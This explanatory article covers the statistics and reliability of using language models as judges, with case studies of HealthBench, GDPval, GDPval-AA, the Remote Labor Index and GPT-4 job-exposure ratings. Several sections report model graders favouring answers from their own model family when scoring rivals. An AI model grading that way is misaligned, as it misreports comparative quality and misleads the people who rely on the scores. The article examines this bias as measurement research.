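In the running example, the judge's average score is 0.60. Allowing for chance, it passes about 60 per cent of the labelled answers, while people pass 50 per cent. Subtracting this gap of 0.10 from the judge's average gives a corrected estimate of 0.50. The corrected estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is.

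The width of the interval depends mostly on how much the judge's error varies from one answer to the next. A constant error, like the 10 points in the earlier example of shared error, doesn't widen the interval, because a single accurate measurement would reveal it. A judge that is too generous on some answers and too harsh on others is harder to correct, even if its average error is zero. The calculation divides the variance of the error by the number of human labels, and the variance of the judge's scores by the number of verdicts. With 200 labels and 10,000 verdicts, the margin in the example is 6.1 points, and increasing the verdicts to a million would reduce it only to 6.0.

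If the judge is poor enough, its errors vary more than the human labels do, and the interval is wider than it would be without the judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the judge, down to none at all. The variance formulas for these methods give the number of labels needed for a margin of 5 points in the running example, assuming that verdicts are free and unlimited:

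| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 385 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 640 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 290 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 240 |

The correction based on error rates does badly here because it uses the labels only to learn about the judge and ignores the information they contain about the model's score. But it still works when the labelled set and the test set have different shares of right answers, as Lee and colleagues show, while prediction-powered inference generally does not. This tempts people to reuse old labels on new models.

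Discouraging results for model judges depend partly on the correction method. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another on MMLU-Pro and found that using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings. On MMMU-Pro, which adds images, it never did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84 per cent accuracy, yet using it would require four times as many human labels as ignoring it. GPT-5.5 is right about 80 per cent of the time, so a judge that accepts nearly every answer can be accurate while barely distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. These figures are for the error-rate correction. A well-weighted version of prediction-powered inference would have done better, but only up to a limit.

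### Why the saving is at most a factor of two

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that a model judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it supplies. The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the correction method is accurate on average and uses only the scores, not the content of the questions. It also assumes that the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are.

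Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge that is no more accurate makes at least 100 mistakes. At best, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers and its only mistakes are 100 false alarms, so half of the 200 flagged answers are actually wrong. The judge has narrowed the search to a fifth of the answers, but its verdict on those is no better than a coin toss, and only human labels can show how many of the flags are correct. Using the judge reduces the variance per human label from 0.09 to 0.05, so each label is as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge. As the model's errors become rarer, this figure approaches 2.

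A judge with the same blind spots as the model does much worse. If it catches only 50 of the wrong answers and raises 50 false alarms, it is still 90 per cent accurate, but each human label is worth only 1.25 labels used without the judge. A model that judges its own answers and approves all of them adds nothing. In general, the judge multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that r² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model.

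New models usually meet that condition. They are often better at the task than any available judge, and judges tend to misgrade answers to questions they cannot solve themselves. Without correction, a judge can rank the best model last. This happens on yes-or-no questions when every model being compared gets right everything the judge does, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong, so the more of them a model gives, the lower its score.

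Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench. When the judge gave right-or-wrong verdicts, the gain stayed below two except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often well below two. Letting the judge give probabilities helped a little. The limit also applies to the newer models in Choi's study, because it depends on how the judge compares with the model it is judging, and both have improved.

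The limit is looser where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle make each human label as useful as four. Even doubling the usefulness of expert labels meaningfully reduces the number needed, though it is far from replacing the experts.

Models can also help choose which answers people should label. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence, then had a simulated auditor check a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, against about 2.8 for a plain random sample. The confidence figures need not be accurate for this to work, because they affect only which answers are checked. This matters because one model's average confidence on MMMU-Pro exceeded its accuracy by 60 points.

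*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses a judge similarly when comparing an updated model with the old version. Answers on which the two versions agree can't change the comparison, so people label only the disagreements, and a judge can direct them to the suspicious ones. The procedure must choose each disagreement before anyone sees its label, and must give every disagreement some minimum chance of selection. The interval then stays valid even if the judge is biased, though a biased judge can waste labels.

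### When people disagree about the right label

These methods assume that each answer has a correct label. Multiple-choice answers do, but there may be no single correct label for whether a comment is toxic or a summary is adequate. When human raters disagree, researchers usually treat the majority or median of their ratings as the correct label.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that requiring a single label for each item can lead people to choose the wrong judge. Suppose the human raters and a judge all think a sarcastic comment could reasonably count as either toxic or not toxic. If they have to pick one, the people may tend to say "not toxic" and the judge "toxic". They appear to disagree, but differ only in how they break the tie. Another judge might notice only one of the readings and match the people by luck.

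The remedy is to let raters mark every label they consider reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option with instructions on when to use it. Guerdan and colleagues show that no analysis can recover this information from forced choices. Across 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models, the question format often changed which judge looked best. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small seventh. When raters could give more than one label, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's consistency with human decisions was 30 per cent worse. If raters can mark unclear cases, a moderator can decide how to handle them, for example by filtering out anything that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading.

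Disagreement among human raters can also make a model judge look better than the raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined ratings of 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe code changes. Six people had rated how well each message explained the reason for the change. On the half of the messages where their ratings differed most, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The people's agreement with one another was only 0.40, so GPT-4 seemed to be a better judge than they were.

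A median is less noisy than one person's ratings, so it is easier to agree with. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant. Looking only at disputed items also makes a model look better relative to the human raters, because the items were selected for those raters' disagreement. On disputed items in a set of code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo appeared to lead the human raters by 0.43. When a person took the judge's place and the items were selected for disagreement among the other raters, that person led by a similar amount, 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python.

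The judges that the original studies had rated best scored below the human baseline across all items on each of the three sets of ratings that He and colleagues examined, though the gap on the smallest set could be due to chance. The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better. The researchers ran them with prompts from the earlier studies, so better prompts might narrow the gap.

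For subjective questions, a corrected score estimates what a particular group of raters would have said under a particular rule for settling disputes. This may differ from the share of answers that are good. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) shows that scoring against a finite panel's labels gives a biased estimate of the score against the true labels, and that a larger panel can be less reliable than a smaller one. When the true labels will eventually be known, it recommends waiting for them, at least for a sample of items.

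### What the human labels must be like

These methods remove the difference between the judge and the human labels, so any mistake in the labels carries over into the result. The people who collect the labels must therefore meet demanding conditions.

Evaluators should choose the answers for humans to label at random from those the judge is scoring, or with known probabilities that the analysis takes into account. Labelling only the answers that the judge scored with low confidence, or that users complained about, gives a misleading picture of its errors on the rest and makes its confident mistakes especially easy to miss.

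The raters should not see the judge's verdicts. Suppose the raters in the running example do see them, and adopt the judge's verdict on half the answers where they would otherwise have disagreed. They now pass 55 per cent of the answers instead of 50, and the prediction-powered estimate is 0.55. The interval also shrinks, because the judge seems to make fewer mistakes. With 200 labels and 10,000 verdicts, it runs from about 0.51 to 0.59 and excludes the true value. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of how models refine scientific hypotheses, avoided this problem by giving two human raters the same instructions as the judge but not showing them its verdicts or each other's labels.

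Raters must also be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies equally to poorly instructed crowdworkers, who are just another biased judge. As models improve, fewer people can spot their errors, and a persuasive wrong answer may fool both the rater and the judge. The correction then counts that answer as right, and more labels from similar raters will not help.

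Finally, the labels have to be independent of any model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested model judges of code quality on 54 cases. Experts scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model.

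## HealthBench and GDPval: model graders for professional work

People often cite two OpenAI tests as evidence of AI's effect on skilled work. HealthBench, from May 2025, scores answers to health questions. GDPval, from October 2025, compares AI models' work with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. For each test, OpenAI built a grader from one of its own models and compared its judgments with those of human experts. Other organisations have since applied the tests to much stronger models, sometimes with different graders, so OpenAI's original comparisons are weak evidence of how well the grading works in these later uses.

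### How HealthBench scores a reply

Each HealthBench question is a conversation that ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. According to the technology site TechRound, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 conversations, ranging from chest pain scares to routine check-ups. *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, in Fierce Healthcare, reports that some of the conversations came from people trying to make a model fail and others were synthetic, so AI helped write the questions as well as mark the answers.

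Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, nearly ten for each conversation, such as a fact the reply must mention or jargon it should avoid. Each is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty for bad advice. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the points for the criteria met divided by the maximum possible, according to OpenAI's description in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

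Suppose a user describes chest pain. The criteria award 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 4 for plain language, and they deduct 8 for advising the user to wait until morning. A plainly worded reply that recommends an ambulance but asks nothing scores 14 out of a possible 20, or 0.70. If GPT-4.1 wrongly decides that the reply also asked how long the pain has lasted, the score rises to 1.00. Random mistakes like this mostly average out over 5,000 conversations, but consistent favouritism by the grader does not.

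Physicians have already decided that a reply about chest pain should mention an ambulance, so GPT-4.1 can check for that without any knowledge of how to treat chest pain. Judging whether an explanation is accurate or complete takes more medical knowledge.

OpenAI tested its grader, GPT-4.1, on 34 "consensus" criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. *Evaluating AI Models for Healthcare with HealthBench* places it in the top half of the physicians who marked the same criteria. This is good evidence for those 34 criteria, but it extends to the rest of the 48,562 only if they are about as easy to mark.

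OpenAI also announced that its latest models outscored doctors on the test. The scoring method may account for part of that lead, since a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, and a busy doctor's reply may be correct but much shorter than a chatbot's.

### A new version with a new grader

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, has 525 cases based on physicians' conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors. According to the paper's abstract, at least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each case. The grader is GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort. Replies lose 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character reply loses about 6 points.

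GPT-5.4 therefore grades its own answers as well as those of competing models. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a page of collected results, lists scores of 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone and 43.7 for answers written by physicians. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* lists 47 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

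If GPT-5.4 is biased towards its own answers by the 4 to 5 points that Pombal and colleagues measured for GPT-5, that would more than explain its 1.1-point lead over Claude and could explain its 4.4-point lead over the physicians. A bias of that size would not explain the 15-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians, which also runs on GPT-5.4.

The choice of cases may bias the comparison the other way. OpenAI selected cases partly because its own current models did poorly on them, which probably lowers those models' scores relative to those of other developers' models. Nobody can tell from the published scores which effect is larger.

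In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, OpenAI cites both versions as measures of ChatGPT's progress. Its rival Anthropic reports results on both in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. A system card is a report on a model's tests and risks that the developer publishes with the model.

According to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, was still using GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench in November 2026. Keeping the same grader makes old and new scores easier to compare. But physicians checked GPT-4.1's grading in 2025, on answers from that period. If developers have since trained models to satisfy similar rubrics, newer answers may contain more of whatever GPT-4.1 wrongly accepts, and physicians would have to grade a sample of them to find out. The physicians' agreement with GPT-4.1 is also not evidence about GPT-5.4 as a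 grader, even though GPT-5.4 is more capable.

HealthBench scores can come from graders other than GPT-4.1. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version hosted by the UK government's AI testers, lets users choose the grader and defaults to GPT-4o-mini, a much smaller model. It also includes a separate task for testing the grader. Comparing two HealthBench scores therefore requires knowing which model graded each one.

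### GDPval's tasks and blind comparisons

GDPval tests whether a model can produce the documents, spreadsheets, drawings and other files that people are paid to make. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task consists of a request, any files needed to carry it out, and the professional's finished work. One of the 220 public tasks, shown in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, is to produce a one-page plan of a touring band's stage, showing where every microphone, amplifier and monitor goes.

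OpenAI's models had some influence on the test's contents. To find occupations that people mostly do on computers, OpenAI had GPT-4o label each occupation's tasks as digital or not, and kept those where at least 60 per cent of the tasks were digital. Its models also screened the submitted tasks for problems, but human reviewers could ignore the models' comments.

For the main results, professionals from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, typically one from a model and one from a human expert. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change the style, so some graders may have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

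The best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The graders judged its work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons, compared with about 39 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5. Because OpenAI used human graders, this result is more credible than a ranking by one of its own models would have been.

The human graders often disagreed. When other professionals reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they judged its work better in 23 per cent of their ratings and catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, in about another 3 per cent. In a win rate, such a failure counts the same as a narrow loss on formatting.

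### The automated substitute

Because these comparisons are slow and expensive, OpenAI also trained an automated grader based on GPT-5 and made it publicly available. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the model's work won, 0 if the human's won and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between their scores. The grader's average agreement with human experts was 65.7 per cent, while the experts' agreement with one another was 70.8 per cent.

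The gap of 5 points is larger than it sounds, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50 per cent. The experts' agreement is 20.8 points above that level and the automated grader's is 15.7 points above it, about three-quarters as much.

Agreement is also easier when the models are weak. A grader that always chooses the human's work will agree with the experts 90 per cent of the time if the model loses nine comparisons in ten, but only 50 per cent of the time if the model wins half. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the least capable models, both between the grader and the experts and among the experts themselves. The average of 65.7 per cent, which includes models as weak as GPT-4o, is therefore a poor guide to how the grader would perform on the models of late 2026.

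OpenAI warned that the grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's own capable models, and linked this to self-preference. Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain this, because the grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement on other developers' models. But low agreement does not show whether the grader scores a model too high or too low. To find that out and correct the scores, OpenAI would need to compare each model's win rate under the grader with its win rate under the experts.

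OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader could not reliably mark them, for example when checking the work required internet access or a programming language other than Python. OpenAI still recommended human experts and said it did not consider the grader a full substitute for them.

OpenAI followed this advice when it tried to improve GPT-5's work. It gave GPT-5 a stricter prompt and had a GPT-5 judge choose the best of four attempts. Human experts then measured a gain of 5 percentage points from the prompting. A grader based on GPT-5 might have overstated the gain by rewarding the same features as the judge that chose the attempts.

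### GDPval-AA: the experts drop out

Artificial Analysis used the 220 public tasks to build its own test, GDPval-AA. It uses a model to compare two models' work with each other, rather than with a professional's. It then converts the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a direct comparison. These ratings don't measure whether a model's work would satisfy an employer.

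At first the only judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis reported testing it for self-preference, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes an early ranking led by models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so any self-preference was not strong enough to put Google first.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, still objected to using a Gemini model as the judge. gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Calls Out GDPval-AA Benchmark as Uninformative* quotes him as saying the benchmark "needs to stop being reported". In June 2026, Artificial Analysis released a second version, which rated human experts at about 1,000. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Mollick criticised this version too, because AI still did the judging and the basis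 for the human rating was unclear.

Version 2.1 draws one judge for each comparison from a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The judge receives the two submissions labeled A and B, in random order and without model names. All tasks with audio or video go to Gemini. Artificial Analysis now fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 and rates every other model relative to it, so the scale no longer depends on a human rating.

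Using judges from three companies reduces self-preference but does not remove it. Suppose each judge gives a model from its own family a 60 per cent chance of beating an equally good rival. If the Claude judge grades a third of a Claude model's comparisons, and the other judges favour neither side, the Claude model wins 53.3 per cent overall, an advantage of about 23 Elo points. Models from OpenAI and Google could gain in the same way, while Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba have no models on the panel.

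An advantage of that size would matter on the late November 2026 leaderboard. Artificial Analysis put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error, about 26 points, already make the order uncertain, and they do not include bias in the judges.

The judges are also weaker than some of the models they grade. Claude Opus 5, one of the judges, scores 1,730 on the leaderboard, so Opus 5.5 should beat it in about 69 per cent of comparisons. Dorner and colleagues showed that judges can misgrade models that are better than they are.

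Artificial Analysis describes in detail how it samples and anonymises the comparisons, but its account of the grading steps does not report how often the current judges agree with professionals. OpenAI's agreement rate of 65.7 per cent is not a substitute, because it comes from a different grader, older models and comparisons with human work. On a separate test of legal work, Artificial Analysis checked another panel of three judges for self-preference and found little. That is encouraging, but the judges were different and used a rubric of yes-or-no criteria.

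GDPval-AA was the most heavily weighted part of the company's Intelligence Index in June 2026. It is no longer in the index, but developers have used it as evidence about their own models. Anthropic reports a result in the Claude Opus 5 system card, and LLM Stats' *GDPval-AA* lists scores for models from Anthropic and DeepSeek, most of which came from the developers.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept the work?

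*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of freelance work from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, used human judges. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and a professional's finished version. All but 10 are private so that developers cannot train on them.

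Three human evaluators independently compare the AI's version of each project with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good. The majority decides whether the AI passes, and the automation rate is the share of projects that it passes.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They also rejected model judges because evaluating the work meant opening dozens of file formats, watching videos and trying out interactive projects, which they considered beyond automated systems in October 2025.

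The best agent in that first round, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or 6 projects out of 240. On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 had come close to parity with professionals in the same month. Humans judged both results, so the choice of judge cannot explain the difference. GDPval's tasks are shorter and come with precise instructions, while the Remote Labor Index uses whole projects, many of them visual. A claim about what AI can do that quotes only one of these figures therefore depends heavily on which work the benchmark includes.

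In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a pass rate of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, 41.3 per cent would be about 99 passes, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

GDPval-AA ranks the two Claude models differently. Fable 5.2 has 1,830 points, 36 fewer than Opus 5.5, and their margins of error overlap. The different ranking means that a GDPval-AA Elo rating is a poor substitute for asking people whether the finished work is acceptable. It does not prove that the model judges are wrong, since the tests use different tasks and settings.

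### What human judging costs and secures

The two human-judged tests differ greatly in how much time they spend on each verdict.

| | GDPval, public tasks | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a professional needs for the work | 6.7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Average time per verdict | 109 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Verdicts per model | 1,980 | 720 |
| Judging time per model | about 3,600 hours | about 137 hours |
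| Agreement between human judges | 70.8% | 94.4% |

The GDPval total is probably too high, because it is calculated as if every verdict took as long as a grader's first look at a task. At OpenAI's estimate of $86 per review, 1,980 reviews would cost about $170,000 per model. The $86 figure is based on median wages, and these experienced professionals would normally earn more.

A smaller study, with the 385 independent verdicts needed for a margin of error of 5 points, would cost about $33,000. If there are no ties and wins are evenly split, adding OpenAI's automated grader would reduce the number of verdicts needed by only about a tenth, even with the best correction, because it agrees with individual experts 65.7 per cent of the time.

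This money pays for human experts, whose mistakes do not come from the same training as GPT-5's. They can still be wrong, or prefer attractive formatting to correct figures, but they have no reason to share the model's particular blind spots.

Human judging also has to stay reliable as models improve. The 94.4 per cent agreement between evaluators on the Remote Labor Index is weak evidence of reliability, because almost all the AI work failed in 2025. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3 per cent of projects would agree 94 per cent of the time. Better evidence comes from comparisons between two AI agents' work, where evaluators could choose either agent or a tie. They agreed 56.9 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance, and chose opposite winners only 5.9 per cent of the time.

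Evaluators could also work quickly in 2025 because many failures were obvious. About 36 per cent of the AI submissions were incomplete and 18 per cent had corrupted files. Eleven minutes may be too short to find a subtle error in a project that took a professional several days. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. They also audited every AI submission that the evaluators had passed, to catch work accepted by mistake. They had 6 such projects to audit for Manus, and would have about 99 for Claude Fable 5.2.

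## GPT-4 rates which jobs GPT-4 could affect

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 rated American jobs for exposure to AI, meaning how much of a job's work an AI system could speed up or do. These ratings are not forecasts of job losses. GPT-4 had only a rubric and a one-line description of each task, whereas the graders in HealthBench and GDPval have finished work to inspect. Economists have since used the scores from this exercise in a large share of their studies of AI and employment.

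### From a task list to a headline

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023; journal version 2024), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The version they used lists 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, and links many of the tasks to 2,087 broader work activities. In the paper's title, "GPTs" stands for both generative pre-trained transformers, the models behind ChatGPT, and general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine.

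Raters using the rubric judge whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering the quality. Quality counts as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. A task is E1, or directly exposed, if ChatGPT or OpenAI's similar Playground could meet this standard on its own. It is E2 if the chatbot alone could not but additional software built on the model could, and E0 if neither could. To rate a task E2, a rater must imagine a product that may not exist and estimate how much time it would save. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50 per cent threshold somewhat arbitrary. They set it high partly because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the estimates.

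The authors collected one set of ratings from people and another from an early version of GPT-4. They labelled the activities that plainly needed physical work, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the rest, along with some of the individual tasks. GPT-4 rated every pairing of task and occupation. The rubric described the models then available through ChatGPT, which were from the older GPT-3.5 family, so GPT-4 was not strictly rating itself. But the authors acknowledge that GPT-4's abilities strongly motivated the rubric.

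An occupation's score is the share of its tasks rated E1 plus half the share rated E2, with tasks that O\*NET calls "core" counting twice as much as "supplemental" ones. Here is an invented occupation, a booker for a music festival:

| Task | Type | Weight | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to performers and their agents | Core | 0.2 | E1 |
| Check contracts against the festival's accounts | Core | 0.2 | E2 |
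| Build a timetable from performers' calendars | Core | 0.2 | E2 |
| Inspect the stages | Core | 0.2 | E0 |
| Draft press notices | Supplemental | 0.1 | E1 |
| Carry equipment | Supplemental | 0.1 | E0 |

The booker's E1 tasks have a total weight of 0.3 and the E2 tasks 0.4, so the score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.5. Eloundou and colleagues also report a lower bound that counts only E1 tasks, here 0.3, and an upper bound that counts E2 tasks in full, here 0.7.

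Their main finding was that about 80 per cent of US workers are in occupations with at least 10 per cent of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent are in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed. Both figures use the half-weighted score, so "half of their tasks" is imprecise. The 19 per cent would include someone whose tasks were all E2. It would also include the booker, although a chatbot alone could speed up only 30 per cent of the job.

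The results depend heavily on the weight given to E2. By the human ratings, 3 per cent of workers have at least half their tasks exposed if only E1 counts, and up to 49 per cent do if E2 counts in full. Using GPT-4's ratings instead makes much less difference to the averages, raising the mean score with E2 at half weight from 0.30 to 0.34.

### How closely GPT-4 matched the people

Similar averages can hide disagreement about individual tasks. GPT-4 and the human raters chose the same category, out of three, for 65.6 per cent of tasks. They agreed on whether a task was E1 for 80.8 per cent. But people gave E1 to only 15 per cent of tasks and GPT-4 to 14 per cent, so they would have agreed on about 75 per cent by chance. These figures imply that GPT-4 gave E1 to only about a third of the tasks that people rated E1. The correlation between their E1 ratings was 0.22.

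With E1 and E2 counted as one category, the human raters and GPT-4 agreed 82.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent by chance, and the correlation between their ratings was 0.65. They broadly agreed about which tasks AI could help with someday, but not about which ones a chatbot could already speed up.

Even this agreement came partly from the researchers adjusting GPT-4's prompt until its answers better matched a sample of human labels. GPT-4's answers also depended on the rubric's wording, and it gave the same label under two versions for only 76 per cent of tasks. Eloundou and colleagues warned that neither set of ratings was ground truth and presented the human ratings as their primary results.

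Three of the four authors, Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Pamela Mishkin, worked at OpenAI, and Manning was also at the research organisation OpenResearch. The fourth, Daniel Rock, was at the University of Pennsylvania. OpenAI sells the technology the rubric describes, and its staff and contractors supplied the human ratings, so those ratings were not an outside check on GPT-4. GPT-4 tended to give the most exposed occupations lower scores than the human raters did.

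"GPTs are GPTs" acknowledges other limits. Its annotators knew language models well but not most of the occupations, and they usually rated an activity without knowing which occupation it belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" is something a casino cashier does in person and an online merchant does on a computer. Barbers scored fairly high on exposure, which the paper calls a curious result of ignoring how important each task is to the job. It also says that if occupations can't be split into separate tasks, the analysis "would largely be invalidated". The scores don't distinguish helping workers from replacing them, and the paper does not predict when the effects would arrive.

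### The same rubric with other models

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, kept the rubric and task descriptions but replaced GPT-4 with ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, then compared the results with GPT-4's original ratings. Across the three newer models, mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a factor of 3.6, and agreement on individual labels ranged from 57 to 73 per cent (full ranges cited in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026, *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*).

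Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Claude rates accountants as highly exposed and Gemini rates them much lower, and that the models' ratings differ similarly for chief executives and advertising managers. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* puts economists' exposure at 10 per cent with GPT-4 as the rater, just over 50 per cent with GPT-5 and 80 per cent with Claude.

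Publications have used the range "14 to 51 per cent" to mean different things. In Northwestern's article, it is the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. In Yin's opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), it is the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". The Financial Times gives nearly the same range, from under 15 to 50 per cent, as the share of jobs at risk.

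Northwestern's version fits the paper, because 51 divided by 14 is 3.6 and the paper reports a 3.6-fold gap in *mean exposure*. The quantity is probably the average share of tasks rated E1. According to the Financial Times, GPT-5's ratings were on average about twice GPT-4's. Doubling GPT-4's mean half-weighted score of 0.34 gives 0.68, well above the top of the range, while doubling its mean for E1 alone, 0.14, gives 0.28, which is within the range.

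Northwestern also quotes Yin as saying that one model puts 3 per cent of occupations at high risk and another puts 51 per cent there. These are shares of occupations, not tasks. In the 2023 human ratings, the average occupation had 14 per cent of its tasks in E1, but only 2.3 per cent of occupations had at least half their tasks there. A model with a mean of 0.14 could therefore easily put 3 per cent of occupations above the halfway mark, and one with a mean of 0.51 could put about half above it.

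### What happens to the employment estimates

Economists often use exposure scores in a difference-in-differences analysis. They compare how employment changed after ChatGPT's release in highly exposed and less exposed occupations, and express the difference as a coefficient. Yin and colleagues found that this coefficient depended on which model supplied the scores. In data on individual workers, its size varied 2.4-fold between models. In data on counties, it ranged from significantly negative to positive but not significant.

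Differences in scale may explain part of the 2.4-fold variation. If two models rank occupations identically but one spreads its scores over twice the range, its coefficient will be half as large. Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, revisited the question using standardised scores and 8.9 million survey records of American workers. The ratings from GPT-4 and the three newer models, and an older index based on the abilities each job requires, all gave significantly negative coefficients for employment, between −0.197 and −0.262. Ogut and Yin do not treat these as the effect of AI, because employment in exposed and less exposed occupations followed different trends before ChatGPT, mainly because of the pandemic.

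A difference in scale cannot turn a negative coefficient positive, so the county result is more troubling. It is still weaker evidence than a clear reversal would be, because a nonsignificant estimate is compatible with zero or a small negative effect, and the two county estimates might not differ significantly from each other.

Northwestern quotes Yin saying that the models' rankings of jobs "barely correlate". That is hard to reconcile with Ogut and Yin's analysis, in which one factor accounts for most of the variation in all four models' scores and the abilities index. Their correlations with that factor are 0.90 to 0.96, which implies correlations above 0.8 between any two of them. The quote and the analysis may concern different scores, which could matter because in 2023 GPT-4 and the human raters barely agreed about E1 but agreed fairly well once E2 counted too.

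High correlations don't show that the common factor is exposure to AI. Rai, in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that GPT-4's scores and the abilities index largely relabel how much of a job is mental work. An index based on the wording of AI patents does not have this problem. In Ogut and Yin's data, it is almost unrelated to the other five measures and gives a slightly positive coefficient. If Rai is right, the models' ratings agree because they all separate desk work from manual work. A fall in employment in "exposed" jobs could then come from anything that hit office workers after 2022, such as a slump in technology hiring. Ogut and Yin's method can't test whether Rai is right, because it treats any distortion common to all the measures as part of exposure.

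### Is the method circular?

Yin and colleagues call the approach circular. In a passage quoted by Northwestern, they write that "the technology being studied serves as the instrument that measures its own reach."

1. A language model produces the score, and the score concerns what language models can do.
2. The score depends on the model's training data and design as well as on the task.
3. Developers keep changing both, so the instrument changes along with the technology.
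4. Nothing outside the models fixes what a given score means.
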